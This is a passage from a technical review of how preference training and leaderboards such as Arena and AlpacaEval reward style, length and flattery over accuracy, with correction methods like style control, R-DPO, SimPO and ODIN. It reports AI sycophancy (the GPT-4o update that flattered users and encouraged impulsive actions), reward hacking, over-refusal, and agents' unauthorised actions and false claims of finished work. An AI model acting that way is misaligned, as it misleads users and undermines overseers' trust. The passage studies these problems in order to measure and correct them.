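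Formatting explains less of the gain in mathematics. On MATH500, reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 20.0% of problems, while correctly reasoned answers in the wrong format fell from 1.8% to 0.8%. The reasoning errors include repetitive and unfinished output, so some of the change may come from learning to finish an answer. The range of problems the model could solve also grew only slightly. With 32 attempts at each of 90 AIME problems, the base model solved 33.3% at least once, and the chat-trained model solved 36.7%.

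In a stricter test, Yin and colleagues started with a model that already answered properly, the one they had trained on verified mathematics, and trained it further on chat with the reward model. MATH500 rose from 79.8 to 83.2 and HumanEval from 82.9 to 84.8, while MBPP fell from 61.1 to 59.9. This procedure is close to how a developer adds preference training to a capable model, and it caused almost no loss of accuracy. However, no control model received the same amount of extra mathematics training, so the model may have improved less than it would have with more mathematics instead of chat.

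The main chat run shows one sign of over-optimisation. Its MBPP score was 60.6 after five passes through the data, 61.1 after ten and 56.4 after fifteen. Over the last five passes, its AlpacaEval score rose from 45.1 to 61.2. The MBPP drop is about 19 of 399 problems, and the HumanEval score didn't fall. With another reward model from the same family, the final MBPP score was 61.4, so the drop may depend on the reward model or be partly chance. If the model after ten passes were the baseline, the drop would count as a loss of 4.7 points.

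### Why the results differ

The starting model accounts for much of the contrast. Qwen3-4B-Base had plenty to gain from learning to answer questions clearly, whereas the reasoning version of Qwen3-32B already solved most AIME problems. When Yin and colleagues started with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a finished chat model, chat training helped much less. MATH500 rose from 43.6 to 47.2, HumanEval from 54.9 to 56.7 and MBPP from 51.4 to 51.6. None of these scores fell, but in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, a reward for judged quality lowered a finished model's GSM8K score, so the starting model can't explain the whole contrast.

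The quality of the reward probably matters too. Yin and colleagues used one of the strongest open reward models, and they suggest it can identify correct reasoning even without a reference answer. Two smaller models from the same family did about as well on MATH500. The ChatGLM reward model agreed with human choices only 65% of the time, and DeepSeek's was trained without comparisons that required reasoning. Yin and colleagues didn't test a weak reward model, or one that strongly favoured bold text and lists. Their result shows that preference training on chat can improve mathematics and code, but it may not hold for a reward model with a serious style bias.

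Training length is harder to compare. Yin and colleagues scored about 61,000 answers in their main runs. DeepSeek's 400 steps would cover about 205,000 if the company kept the batch size from its earlier stage, though some of those answers received verifiable rewards. DeepSeek warns that more steps with the preference reward may lead to reward hacking. Lin and colleagues' common-sense scores rose before they fell, so two studies could disagree just because one stopped training sooner.

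The choice of test can even reverse the result. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their aligned versions at predicting people's choices in games. In games with several rounds, such as bargaining, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In one-shot games, the aligned model was the better predictor about four times as often as the base model. The study doesn't test style or factual accuracy, but testing only one kind of game would have shown either a large decline or a clear improvement after alignment.

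### Attributing a loss to style

The change in a model's score after preference training combines the effects of the prompts, the reward, the training method and the amount of training. Yin and colleagues trained two models on the same mathematics problems, changing only the reward. The one trained with the reward model scored 3.5 points lower on MBPP and 1.8 lower on HumanEval. When the training prompts were a broader set of questions with known answers, the gaps were 6.1 and 6.2 points. Since the prompts were the same within each comparison, the reward is the likely cause of these gaps.

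That still doesn't show that style caused the loss, because a reward model can mistake a wrong answer for a right one whatever its tone or layout, while a verifier rewards correctness directly. To isolate the effect of style, researchers would need two reward models that judge substance equally well, with only one favouring the style. They could then train a copy of the same chat model with each, and the difference between the copies' benchmark scores would be the loss due to style.

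Such a loss is possible even if the model improves overall. For example, if a model rose from 70% to 78% with the biased reward but would have reached 81% with the neutral one, the style bias lowered its score by 3 points. Neither a gain such as the one on MATH500 nor losses such as Qwen3's are therefore enough to determine whether the style bias reduced accuracy.

### The GPT-4o update

In the best-known failure of preference training in a released product, ordinary tests missed a change in the model's behaviour. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and explained the failure in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

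The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

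OpenAI's standard pre-release evaluations cover mathematics, coding and chat, and the company says the results generally looked good. The small group of users who received the new version in a trial also seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. None of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

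The episode is strong evidence that a reward tied to users' approval can contribute to sycophancy. OpenAI reported no loss of ability in mathematics or code and published no benchmark scores for the two versions, so the episode isn't evidence of such a loss. A sycophantic model can still make more factual errors in conversation by agreeing with users' false beliefs. Its benchmark scores could stay the same, because most benchmark questions don't include the user's opinion.

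## Separating style from substance in evaluation

A preference leaderboard ranks chat models by how often people, or other models acting as judges, choose their answers. The best known is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. A model can rise in such a ranking while its accuracy stays the same, because voters also reward style and the two answers are often equally accurate.

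Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, studied about 128,000 English-language Arena votes. They had a language model, GLM 5.2, grade the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10. Among the votes that ended in a win or a tie, roughly four in ten compared answers with the same grade. They estimate that, all else equal, an average user picks an answer graded 10 over one graded 7 in 57% of cases, and picks the longer of two answers in 60% of cases when their lengths differ by one standard deviation. By these estimates, a developer whose answers were all graded 7 would win more votes by making them one standard deviation longer than by raising their grades to 10.

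### What judge models reward

Developers often replace human voters with a judge model, which is cheaper. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) examined Arena-Hard-Auto, a 500-question benchmark in which a judge compares each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4. They asked four judges for an overall verdict and separate verdicts on five criteria. Across the models they tested, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.963 with completeness, 0.881 with correctness, 0.727 with safety and 0.114 with conciseness.

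These figures don't show that the judges ignored correctness, since 0.881 is also a strong correlation. A judge that already had a favourite might have given it a better mark for style. In a more direct experiment, Feuer and colleagues altered the answers of their highest-scoring model, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, and measured how much its score fell.

| Change to every answer | Share of the score lost |
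|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Text compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The comparison is uneven because sarcasm changed the whole answer, while the error changed only one fact. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is a small model and may have missed many of the errors. Even so, a model that got an important fact wrong in every answer would have kept 87% of its score.

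Feuer and colleagues also combined 19 existing tests of knowledge, safety and instruction following, all with known answers, and used them to test models before and after DPO. One model's score from the Arena-Hard judge rose from 18.0 to 40.8, while its world knowledge score fell from 23.6% to 21.8%. Its safety score rose by 5.0 points and its instruction-following score by 1.9. Two other models also scored higher on Arena-Hard but lost 1.0 and 1.8 points of world knowledge. All three runs used the same preference data and had no style-neutral control, so they don't show that style caused the losses.

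The paper has too little data to support its claim that judges' preferences do not correlate with scores on tests with known answers. Among eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores had a correlation of 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of such tests. With eight models, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to differ reliably from zero, so the data are compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong one.

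A later paper, *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, splits a judge's preference into two parts. "Desirability" covers correctness, toxicity and consistency, and is independent of length. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the answer, which depends on length. In the paper's controlled experiments, length affected the verdicts through information mass, which suggests that judges favour long answers partly because they contain more information.

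Asking judges a narrower question may also make them more reliable. Fradkin and colleagues told GLM 5.2 to grade only accuracy and disregard style, length and tone. When Claude Opus 4.8 graded a sample of the same answers, the two models chose the same band (low, middle or high) in 81% of cases. Their disagreements were not significantly linked to length, tables or emojis. However, two judges can share a bias, and partly correct answers remained hard to grade. Claude put only 46% of the answers from GLM's middle band in the middle band.

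Arena now uses automatic judges too. According to its *Product Changelog*, a ranking launched in July 2026 relies on reward models based on millions of user preferences. The ranking may therefore favor the styles those users prefer.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval gives 805 instructions to a model and to a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, estimates the probability that the model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) raised the baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers from 50.0% to 64.3% just by telling it to answer in as much detail as possible. Telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

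Their correction has two steps. They first fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, in which the probability that model *m* beats baseline *b* on instruction *x* is

$$\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\delta_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The model term compares the general quality of the two models. In the length term, ℓ is the length of an answer, *s* is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. The tanh function makes each additional word count for less, so a length lead of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a lead of three counts as 0.995. The instruction term uses δ<sub>x</sub>, the difficulty of an instruction for the baseline, because some instructions are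 harder for it than others.

They then set the length term to zero, keep the other two terms and average over the instructions:

$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = 100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\delta_x\big)\big]$$

The result is an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. A model compared with itself still scores 50%, and swapping the two models still turns a win rate of 70% into one of 30%.

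| Model | Ordinary win rate, concise answers | Ordinary win rate, detailed answers | Length-controlled win rate, concise answers | Length-controlled win rate, detailed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |

The correction removed almost all of the effect for Mixtral, but Claude 2.1 still scored 12 points higher when it answered in detail than when it answered concisely. Some of that gain may be justified, since a detailed answer can be a better one.

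Across 38 models, correcting for length raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). This suggests that the judge favored longer answers more than Arena's voters did. Those voters also favor longer answers, so the higher correlation is not evidence that the corrected score measures accuracy.

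Dubois and colleagues also had to prevent developers from cheating by cutting answers short whenever the model was doing badly. The regression would then attribute those losses to shortness, and setting the length term to zero would erase them. A weak penalty on φ prevents this by making the regression attribute poor results to the model term first.

### Arena's style control

Arena applies a similar correction to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method. It is the post by Li and colleagues cited in the first section, and LMSYS is the group that ran Arena at the time. The method adds style terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

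$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_k\gamma_k z_k\Big),\qquad z_k=\text{normalise}\Big(\frac{f_k^A-f_k^B}{f_k^A+f_k^B}\Big)$$

Here β is a model's strength, *f<sub>k</sub>* is the amount of style feature *k* in an answer, and γ<sub>k</sub> is that feature's effect on votes. The original features were length in tokens and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so a 20-token gap becomes 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. Normalising then puts the features in comparable units. The regression estimates all the β and γ values together, and the leaderboard ranks models by β.

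Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, and its answers are 0.8 standard units longer. The log-odds of a win, the logarithm of wins divided by losses, are log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. If the length coefficient is 0.5, length accounts for 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of this. The remaining 0.005 corresponds to a win rate of about 50%, so the two models would be about equally strong at equal length.

If A's answers are always 0.8 units longer than B's, votes between the two can't separate the effect of length from A's strength. The votes determine only the combined contribution of 0.405, so a strength of 0.405 with a length coefficient of zero fits them as well as a strength of 0.005 with a coefficient of 0.5. Arena can separate the two effects because it estimates one length coefficient from the votes on all models, assuming that length affects votes as much for A's answers as for other models'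 answers.

AlpacaEval estimates φ separately for each model, so it can't use data from other models in this way. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate is unreliable for a model whose answers are always longer than the baseline's, and that AlpacaEval does not check for this. In one of the paper's experiments, training lengthened answers by 1,883 characters on average. The paper suggests prompting such a model for shorter answers, so that the regression has both longer and shorter answers to compare.

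The coefficients Arena measured are about half the size of the one in the example. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues published a second set in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, after adding emojis and five categories of tone.

| Feature | August 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emojis | not included | −0.004 |
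| Very positive tone | not included | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | not included | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | not included | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | not included | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | not included | −0.003 |

With the 2025 length coefficient, model A would keep an adjusted win rate of about 55%. Length matters far more than any other feature in the table. Formatting looks more important if the regression omits length. The 2024 coefficient for lists then rises from 0.031 to 0.111, probably because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

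Even modest style coefficients can reorder a crowded leaderboard. In 2024, controlling for style left the top model in first but moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The newsletter Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* had already examined GPT-4o-mini's votes against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style full of lists and line breaks, and that Claude refused slightly too many requests. Style control adjusts for the lists but not for the refusals.

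Arena has since published its ranking code. According to LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the style-controlled leaderboards still use a Bradley–Terry model with added features. Arena continues to change these features, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes two additions from May 2026 that are unrelated to style. One corrects for a bias towards the left-hand answer in a new kind of vote, and the other corrects for voters favouring models from the company whose model wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Arena found that style affects votes differently on its search leaderboard, and in August 2025 it returned to the ordinary formula there while it studied the difference.

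### Objections to the corrections

When a regression removes the effect of length, it also removes the value of any useful content that made the answer longer. If half of the 0.5 coefficient in the example reflects padding and half reflects extra steps that users needed, the fair deduction would be 0.2, which would leave model A with 55% of the votes instead of 50%. Neither regression can separate padding from useful steps, because neither includes a measure of content. To address this, LMSYS proposes randomised trials of length and formatting.

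Style control also does not adjust for features missing from its list. A model's adjusted strength therefore reflects its warmth, expressed confidence and refusal rate as well as its accuracy. The tone categories that Chen and colleagues added cover some of these features. In the raw votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. These win rates do not adjust for the strength of the models, so they may overstate the appeal of a cheerful tone if the better models were also more cheerful.

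Very negative answers won 65% of votes against negative ones. Chen and colleagues think this is probably because some users ask to be insulted for fun. A single coefficient for each tone can't distinguish those requests from ordinary questions.

Developers can also adapt to a published list of style features. If extra headers no longer improve a model's rank, a developer can train for a feature that the regression doesn't include, such as flattery. Arena can add that feature later, but by then the developer may have moved on to another. A correction based on past votes therefore works best before developers train against it.

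### How much users care about accuracy

The Arena and AlpacaEval regressions estimate average effects and leave accuracy out. Fradkin and colleagues include it, and also estimate how much users differ. In simplified form, a user's utility from an answer is

$$U = \text{model effect} + \sum_k b_k\,f_k - a\,L(s) + \text{noise}$$

where *b<sub>k</sub>* is the user's taste for style feature *f<sub>k</sub>*, *a* is the weight the user gives to accuracy, and *L*(*s*) is the cost of an accuracy grade *s*. A perfect grade of 10 costs nothing. For the average user, a grade of 9 costs 0.13 in log-odds, a 7 costs 0.29, a 3 costs 1.3 and a 0 costs 5.2. Users therefore punish bad errors much more than small ones, and pick an answer graded 7 over one graded 3 in 73% of cases.

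The table shows seven of the 13 style features used. The last column is calculated from the average and the spread, assuming that tastes follow a normal distribution.

| Feature | Average effect (log-odds) | Standard deviation across users | Users who like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 0.39 | 0.30 | 91% |
| Table | 0.16 | 0.78 | 58% |
| Emoji | 0.10 | 0.99 | 54% |
| Bold text | 0.06 | 0.26 | 59% |
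| Link | −0.06 | 1.5 | 48% |
| Assertive hedging | −0.05 | 0.41 | 45% |
| Tentative hedging | −0.10 | 0.30 | 37% |

Models lose a few votes for both "assertive" hedging, presumably wording that signals confidence, and "tentative" hedging, presumably wording that signals doubt. On average, tentative hedging loses slightly fewer votes than a drop in accuracy from 10 to 9. The reward models audited earlier penalized doubt far more, and more than a third of users seem to like tentative hedging. A developer who trained on average votes would still have a small incentive to remove expressions of doubt, even for users who want them.

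Users also differ in how much weight they give to accuracy. In the main model, 16% give it none, but this figure depends on an assumption that nobody prefers inaccurate answers. In a version without that assumption, which fits equally well, 10% of users mildly prefer inaccurate answers. Another version, which fits better, divides users into three groups: about 35% give accuracy almost no weight, 48% give it a fifth of the average weight, and 17% give it 5.3 times the average. The last group accounts for about 90% of the total weight on accuracy.

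Users may care about accuracy even if their votes give it a low weight. Many ask questions because they don't know the answer, so they can't tell which of two confident replies is wrong. Errors by GLM 5.2 in judging accuracy would also make accuracy look less important than it is, whereas a program can measure length exactly. Fradkin and colleagues could not follow most users over time, so some of the apparent differences between users may be variation from one vote to the next.

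Users care less about accuracy on prompts where the winning answers tend to be long and heavily formatted. An increase of one standard deviation in this tendency reduces the penalty for an error by 42%.

Fradkin and colleagues then simulated a service that chooses among ten models' answers to suit each user's tastes. Its answers won 65% of the simulated votes against Gemini 2.5 Pro's, although the models it chose averaged 63 on an index of benchmark scores and Gemini scored 70. They also told Gemini to write in the style each user liked. The restyled answers won 68% of the simulated votes with little change in judged accuracy, and 42% of the gain in utility came from adding links, which the simulation counted whether or not they worked. These results are predictions from users' estimated tastes, since no one voted on the new answers.

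### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

In April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick appeared on Arena as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a different version from the one Meta had released for download. Arena explained that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's reading of the rules did not match what Arena expected. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and added the downloadable version to the site.

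The ranking thus misled developers about the model they could use. Style seems to have contributed to the experimental version's rank, since it dropped when Chen and colleagues controlled for formatting, emojis and tone. The episode doesn't show that tuning for votes made the model less accurate, because neither Arena's statement nor their analysis compares the accuracy of the two versions.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) investigates a related problem, in which companies tested several unreleased versions of a model on Arena and reported scores selectively. In a passage that Willison quotes, its researchers say they learned of the practice in November 2024, after asking why Arena was showing their model to voters less often than commercial ones.

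Reporting only the best score from several versions of a model inflates that score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and each measured score has random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score will be about 7.7 points too high on average. If the versions differ in style, the company can find out which style voters like and release the version that uses it.

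Arena has since changed its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, requires a company that wants a ranking before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Since September 2025, Arena has also marked the score of a model first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the model receives enough votes after its release. These new votes reduce the score inflation that comes from picking a lucky version.

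These rules address companies substituting one model for another. Companies may still test several versions privately and tune the released model for votes, and Arena shares conversation data from the private tests to help them improve their models. Users would then get the model that voters saw, but its rank would still be weak evidence of its accuracy.

### Testing style and substance together

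The simplest improvement is to report preference and accuracy separately for the same model. Yin and colleagues do this by listing style-controlled Arena-Hard scores (77.0 for chat training and 62.8 for mathematics training) beside results in mathematics and code. Separate tests can still miss an error that appears only in a particular style, because the questions used to measure accuracy are rarely the ones people vote on.

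Fixed-content rewrites solve this by using the same answers for both purposes. Human voters could judge answers like those in RM-Bench, which has a correct and a wrong answer to each question, both written in several styles.

Suppose voters choose a correct answer over a wrong one 73% of the time when both are plain, and a warm answer over a plain one 60% of the time when both are correct. The log-odds are about 1.0 and 0.4. If the effects add, a plain correct answer should beat a warm wrong one with log-odds of 0.6, or about 64% of the time. If it wins only 55% of the time, warmth is also making the error harder to notice or easier to forgive. Style control would not reveal this, because it uses the same value for warmth in right and wrong answers.

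Rewrites show how voters or judges respond to errors, but not how often a chat model makes them. To measure that, researchers need to ask the model questions with known answers in realistic conversations. EMOFACT adds emotional sentences to such questions, and other tests have the user state a false belief. The grader should compare each reply with a reference answer so that a confident or friendly tone does not affect the mark. Users can rate the same replies for helpfulness and tone. A developer could then see whether a model version that people prefer also agrees with more false claims.

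Arena has begun to measure some failures without relying on votes. Its Alignment Index, launched in October 2026, uses real sessions with AI agents to track unauthorised actions, false attribution and false claims of completed work. The index covers agents' conduct and does not replace a test of factual accuracy.

Wu and colleagues likewise recommend that anyone testing a change of persona also test the model's factual accuracy and its tendency to affirm false beliefs, in the field where people will use it. They add that researchers should record exactly which service they tested and when. In September 2026, Xiaomi replaced its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model with a less repetitive version under the same name. A preference score from before the change and an accuracy score from after it would come from two different models.

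## Correcting the reward

Style control adjusts a leaderboard after people have voted. Developers can also correct for style before training, so that style adds little or nothing to the reward. Most of these methods target length, which a program can count. Their trials mostly report win rates. In the largest set of mathematics scores, models lost accuracy on GSM8K whether or not the training corrected for length.

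### Length penalties

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount for every token:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha\,\ell(y)$$

Here ℓ(*y*) is the length of the answer and α is the penalty per token. Suppose a reward model scores three answers to the same question.

| Answer | Tokens | Reward, α = 0 | Reward, α = 0.005 | Reward, α = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare guess, wrong | 40 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
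| Complete and correct | 200 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Correct but padded | 400 | 3.6 | 1.6 | −2.4 |

Without a length penalty, the padded answer scores highest. With a penalty of α = 0.005 per token the complete answer does, and at 0.015 the wrong guess does. Any α between 0.003 and about 0.009 would put the complete answer first here, but the safe range depends on the question. If the working for a hard problem takes 1,000 tokens more than a guess, a penalty of 0.005 lowers its score by 5 points relative to the guess. The reward model would have to score the worked solution 5 points higher before the penalty for the two to tie, which in the Bradley–Terry model means preferring it 99.3% of the time. A penalty that suits chat can therefore be far too large for mathematics.

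*ODIN* (2024) tested the penalty by training Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, with reinforcement learning. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers to 300 open-ended prompts with the original model's. Among models with the same average answer length, those trained with the penalty scored better than those trained without it. Zhao and colleagues had less success when they used different reward models to relabel 8,000 preference pairs, then trained on those pairs with DPO. For Qwen2.5-7B, the penalty shortened answers from 254 tokens to 227, but the length-controlled win rate fell from 58.6% to 57.7%. For Gemma2-9B, the win rate rose by less than half a point. These comparisons measured preferences, so they don't show whether the penalty affected accuracy.

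### A length term in DPO

DPO has no separate reward from which to subtract a penalty. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, put the penalty into the RLHF objective and repeated the derivation of DPO. The best policy for the penalised objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\alpha\,\ell(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

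Solving for *r* gives the usual DPO reward, *s*(*y*) = β log(π<sub>θ</sub>/π<sub>ref</sub>), plus αℓ(*y*) and a prompt term that cancels. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss called R-DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l) + \alpha\,\ell(y_w) - \alpha\,\ell(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The term αℓ(*y<sub>w</sub>*) penalizes length despite its plus sign. If the preferred answer is longer, part of the preference is attributed to length, which leaves less for the model to learn. With α at 0.01 and a preferred answer 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the extra term is 1. At the start of training, this cuts the weight of the pair's gradient from 0.50 to 0.27. If the preferred answer is instead 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73, so the model learns almost three times as much from that pair.

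Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons and on summaries of Reddit posts. In the dialogues, the preferred answers averaged 80 tokens and the rejected ones 76. Ordinary DPO amplified this small difference, producing answers about twice as long as those in the data. R-DPO kept lengths much closer to the SFT model's. When the researchers compared R-DPO models with DPO models of similar answer length, using GPT-4 as the judge, R-DPO's win rate was nearly 20% higher in dialogue and nearly 15% higher in summarisation. The DPO models in that comparison also had a higher β, which held them closer to the reference model, so the length term may not explain the whole difference. The researchers did not test mathematics, code or factual accuracy.

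### SimPO and the GSM8K results

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, divide by length instead of subtracting it. Their reward is the average log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{\ell(y_w)}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{\ell(y_l)}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

The constant γ is the margin by which the preferred answer's score should exceed the other's, and the loss needs no reference model. Dividing by length matters because total log-probability falls with every token. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.5, a 50-token answer has a log-probability of −35 and a 100-token answer has −69, although the average per token is −0.69 for both. Training on totals would force the model to inflate the probability of long answers whenever annotators preferred them.

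SimPO beat DPO on chat, by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, but its answers were not always shorter. Starting from a Mistral-7B base model, SimPO's answers averaged 1,868 characters and DPO's averaged 1,477. Without dividing the reward by answer length, SimPO's average would have been 2,345.

Meng and colleagues also published accuracy scores for SimPO, DPO and R-DPO, using Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The "base" versions had received only supervised fine-tuning on chat, while the "instruct" versions were finished chat models. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in percent.

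| Starting model | Before | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | 28.1 | 21.8 | 18.1 | 22.2 |
| Mistral, instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 37.0 | 35.3 |
| Llama 3, base | 46.3 | 38.7 | 39.3 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3, instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 43.9 | 50.7 |
| Average | 45.9 | 37.6 | 34.6 | 34.9 |

All 12 trained models scored below their starting point. The length-corrected methods did slightly worse on average than plain DPO, and neither beat it by a full point in any row. Length bias is also a poor explanation for the largest DPO loss, because Llama 3's instruct version lost 19 points in mathematics while its chat answers shortened slightly, from 1,920 characters to 1,883.

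Some of the drop in scores may not reflect lost ability. Meng and colleagues suggest that the training data, the settings or a mismatch in the chat template used for testing could be responsible. They also mention an explanation specific to mathematics. DPO-style losses widen the gap in probability between two answers but can make both less probable, and the right and wrong answers to a sum such as 2 + 2 = 4 may differ by a single token. Adding a term that trains the model to imitate the preferred answer addresses this. With a stronger reward model, SimPO later scored 55.7% on GSM8K without such a term and 64.1% with it. Since the length correction was the same in both runs, it can't have caused the whole drop.

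Llama 3's instruct version changed by less than 1.5 points on MMLU, a test of knowledge, under all three methods, and its TruthfulQA score rose from 51.7% to between 59% and 61%. A developer who ran only these two tests would have missed the damage to mathematics.

Two other papers report more favourable results. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), DPO lowered the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on seven knowledge and common-sense tests by 3.3 points, while SimPO raised it by 1.1. However, the model scored only 43% on MMLU before this training, while Meng and colleagues measured 67% for its predecessor, so the test set-up may have depressed the scores. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how DPO counts the probability of the extra tokens in a longer answer. It reports better performance, especially in reasoning, with answers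 10–40% shorter. The outcome may therefore depend on how a method corrects for length.

### Reward models that separate length from quality

A developer who uses RLHF can instead remove the bias from the reward model. Shen and colleagues trained a large reward model together with a small one. The small model received inputs with random noise added, which hid most of the meaning but not the length. It therefore learned mainly the length bias. They then discarded the small model and used the large one for reinforcement learning.

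*ODIN* achieves a similar separation inside a single model. The reward model has two output layers, or heads, which produce a quality score *r*<sub>Q</sub> and a length score *r*<sub>L</sub>. During training, their sum has to predict which answer annotators preferred. Two further terms pull the heads apart:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}(r_Q + r_L) + \lambda_1\big(|\rho(r_Q,\ell)| - \rho(r_L,\ell)\big) + \lambda_2\,|W_Q W_L^{\top}|$$

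ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The middle term is lowest when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score tracks it perfectly. The last term makes the weights of the two heads, *W*<sub>Q</sub> and *W*<sub>L</sub>, perpendicular. Both terms would also be small if the quality head's weights shrank to nothing, so the researchers fix the size of the weights. Reinforcement learning then uses only *r*<sub>Q</sub>.

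On the OpenAssistant data, where annotators had preferred the longer answer in 66% of test pairs, the quality head's correlation with length was −0.03. It agreed with annotators on 69.2% of pairs, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. When annotators preferred the shorter answer, the quality head agreed with them 45.4% of the time, compared with 39.3% for the ordinary model. This was still worse than guessing, so the quality head misjudged short answers despite its near-zero correlation with length across the dataset.

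Eight students who compared answers of similar length preferred the models trained with *ODIN*. The researchers also ran four tests with known answers. The scores below are for models whose answers averaged about 245 tokens.

| Test | Before | Ordinary reward model | *ODIN* |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 36.9 | 36.7 | 37.1 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 29.0 | 28.9 | 29.1 |
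| MMLU | 49.8 | 49.7 | 49.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 32.7 | 33.9 | 34.7 |

The ordinary reward model had done almost no harm, so the correction had little to prevent, and it did no harm itself. When responses averaged 260 tokens, scores on BBH and MMLU were slightly higher with the ordinary reward model than with the corrected one. The trial didn't include GSM8K or a coding test.

Correlation measures only straight-line relationships. If answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens scored 1, 3 and 1, the correlation with length would be zero, but the reward would still push every answer towards 200 tokens. Zhao and colleagues' bias fitting deals with such curves. They first train an ordinary reward model, bias included. A small network *f* then learns to predict the reward from length alone, which produces a curve of any shape. Finally, they retrain the reward model to rank the preference pairs correctly while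 keeping its scores uncorrelated with that curve:

$$\text{fit } f:\ \max_f\,|\rho(r, f(\ell))|, \qquad \text{correct } r:\ \min_r\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}(r) + |\rho(r, f(\ell))|$$

The two steps alternate every eight updates, because the curve changes as the reward model does.

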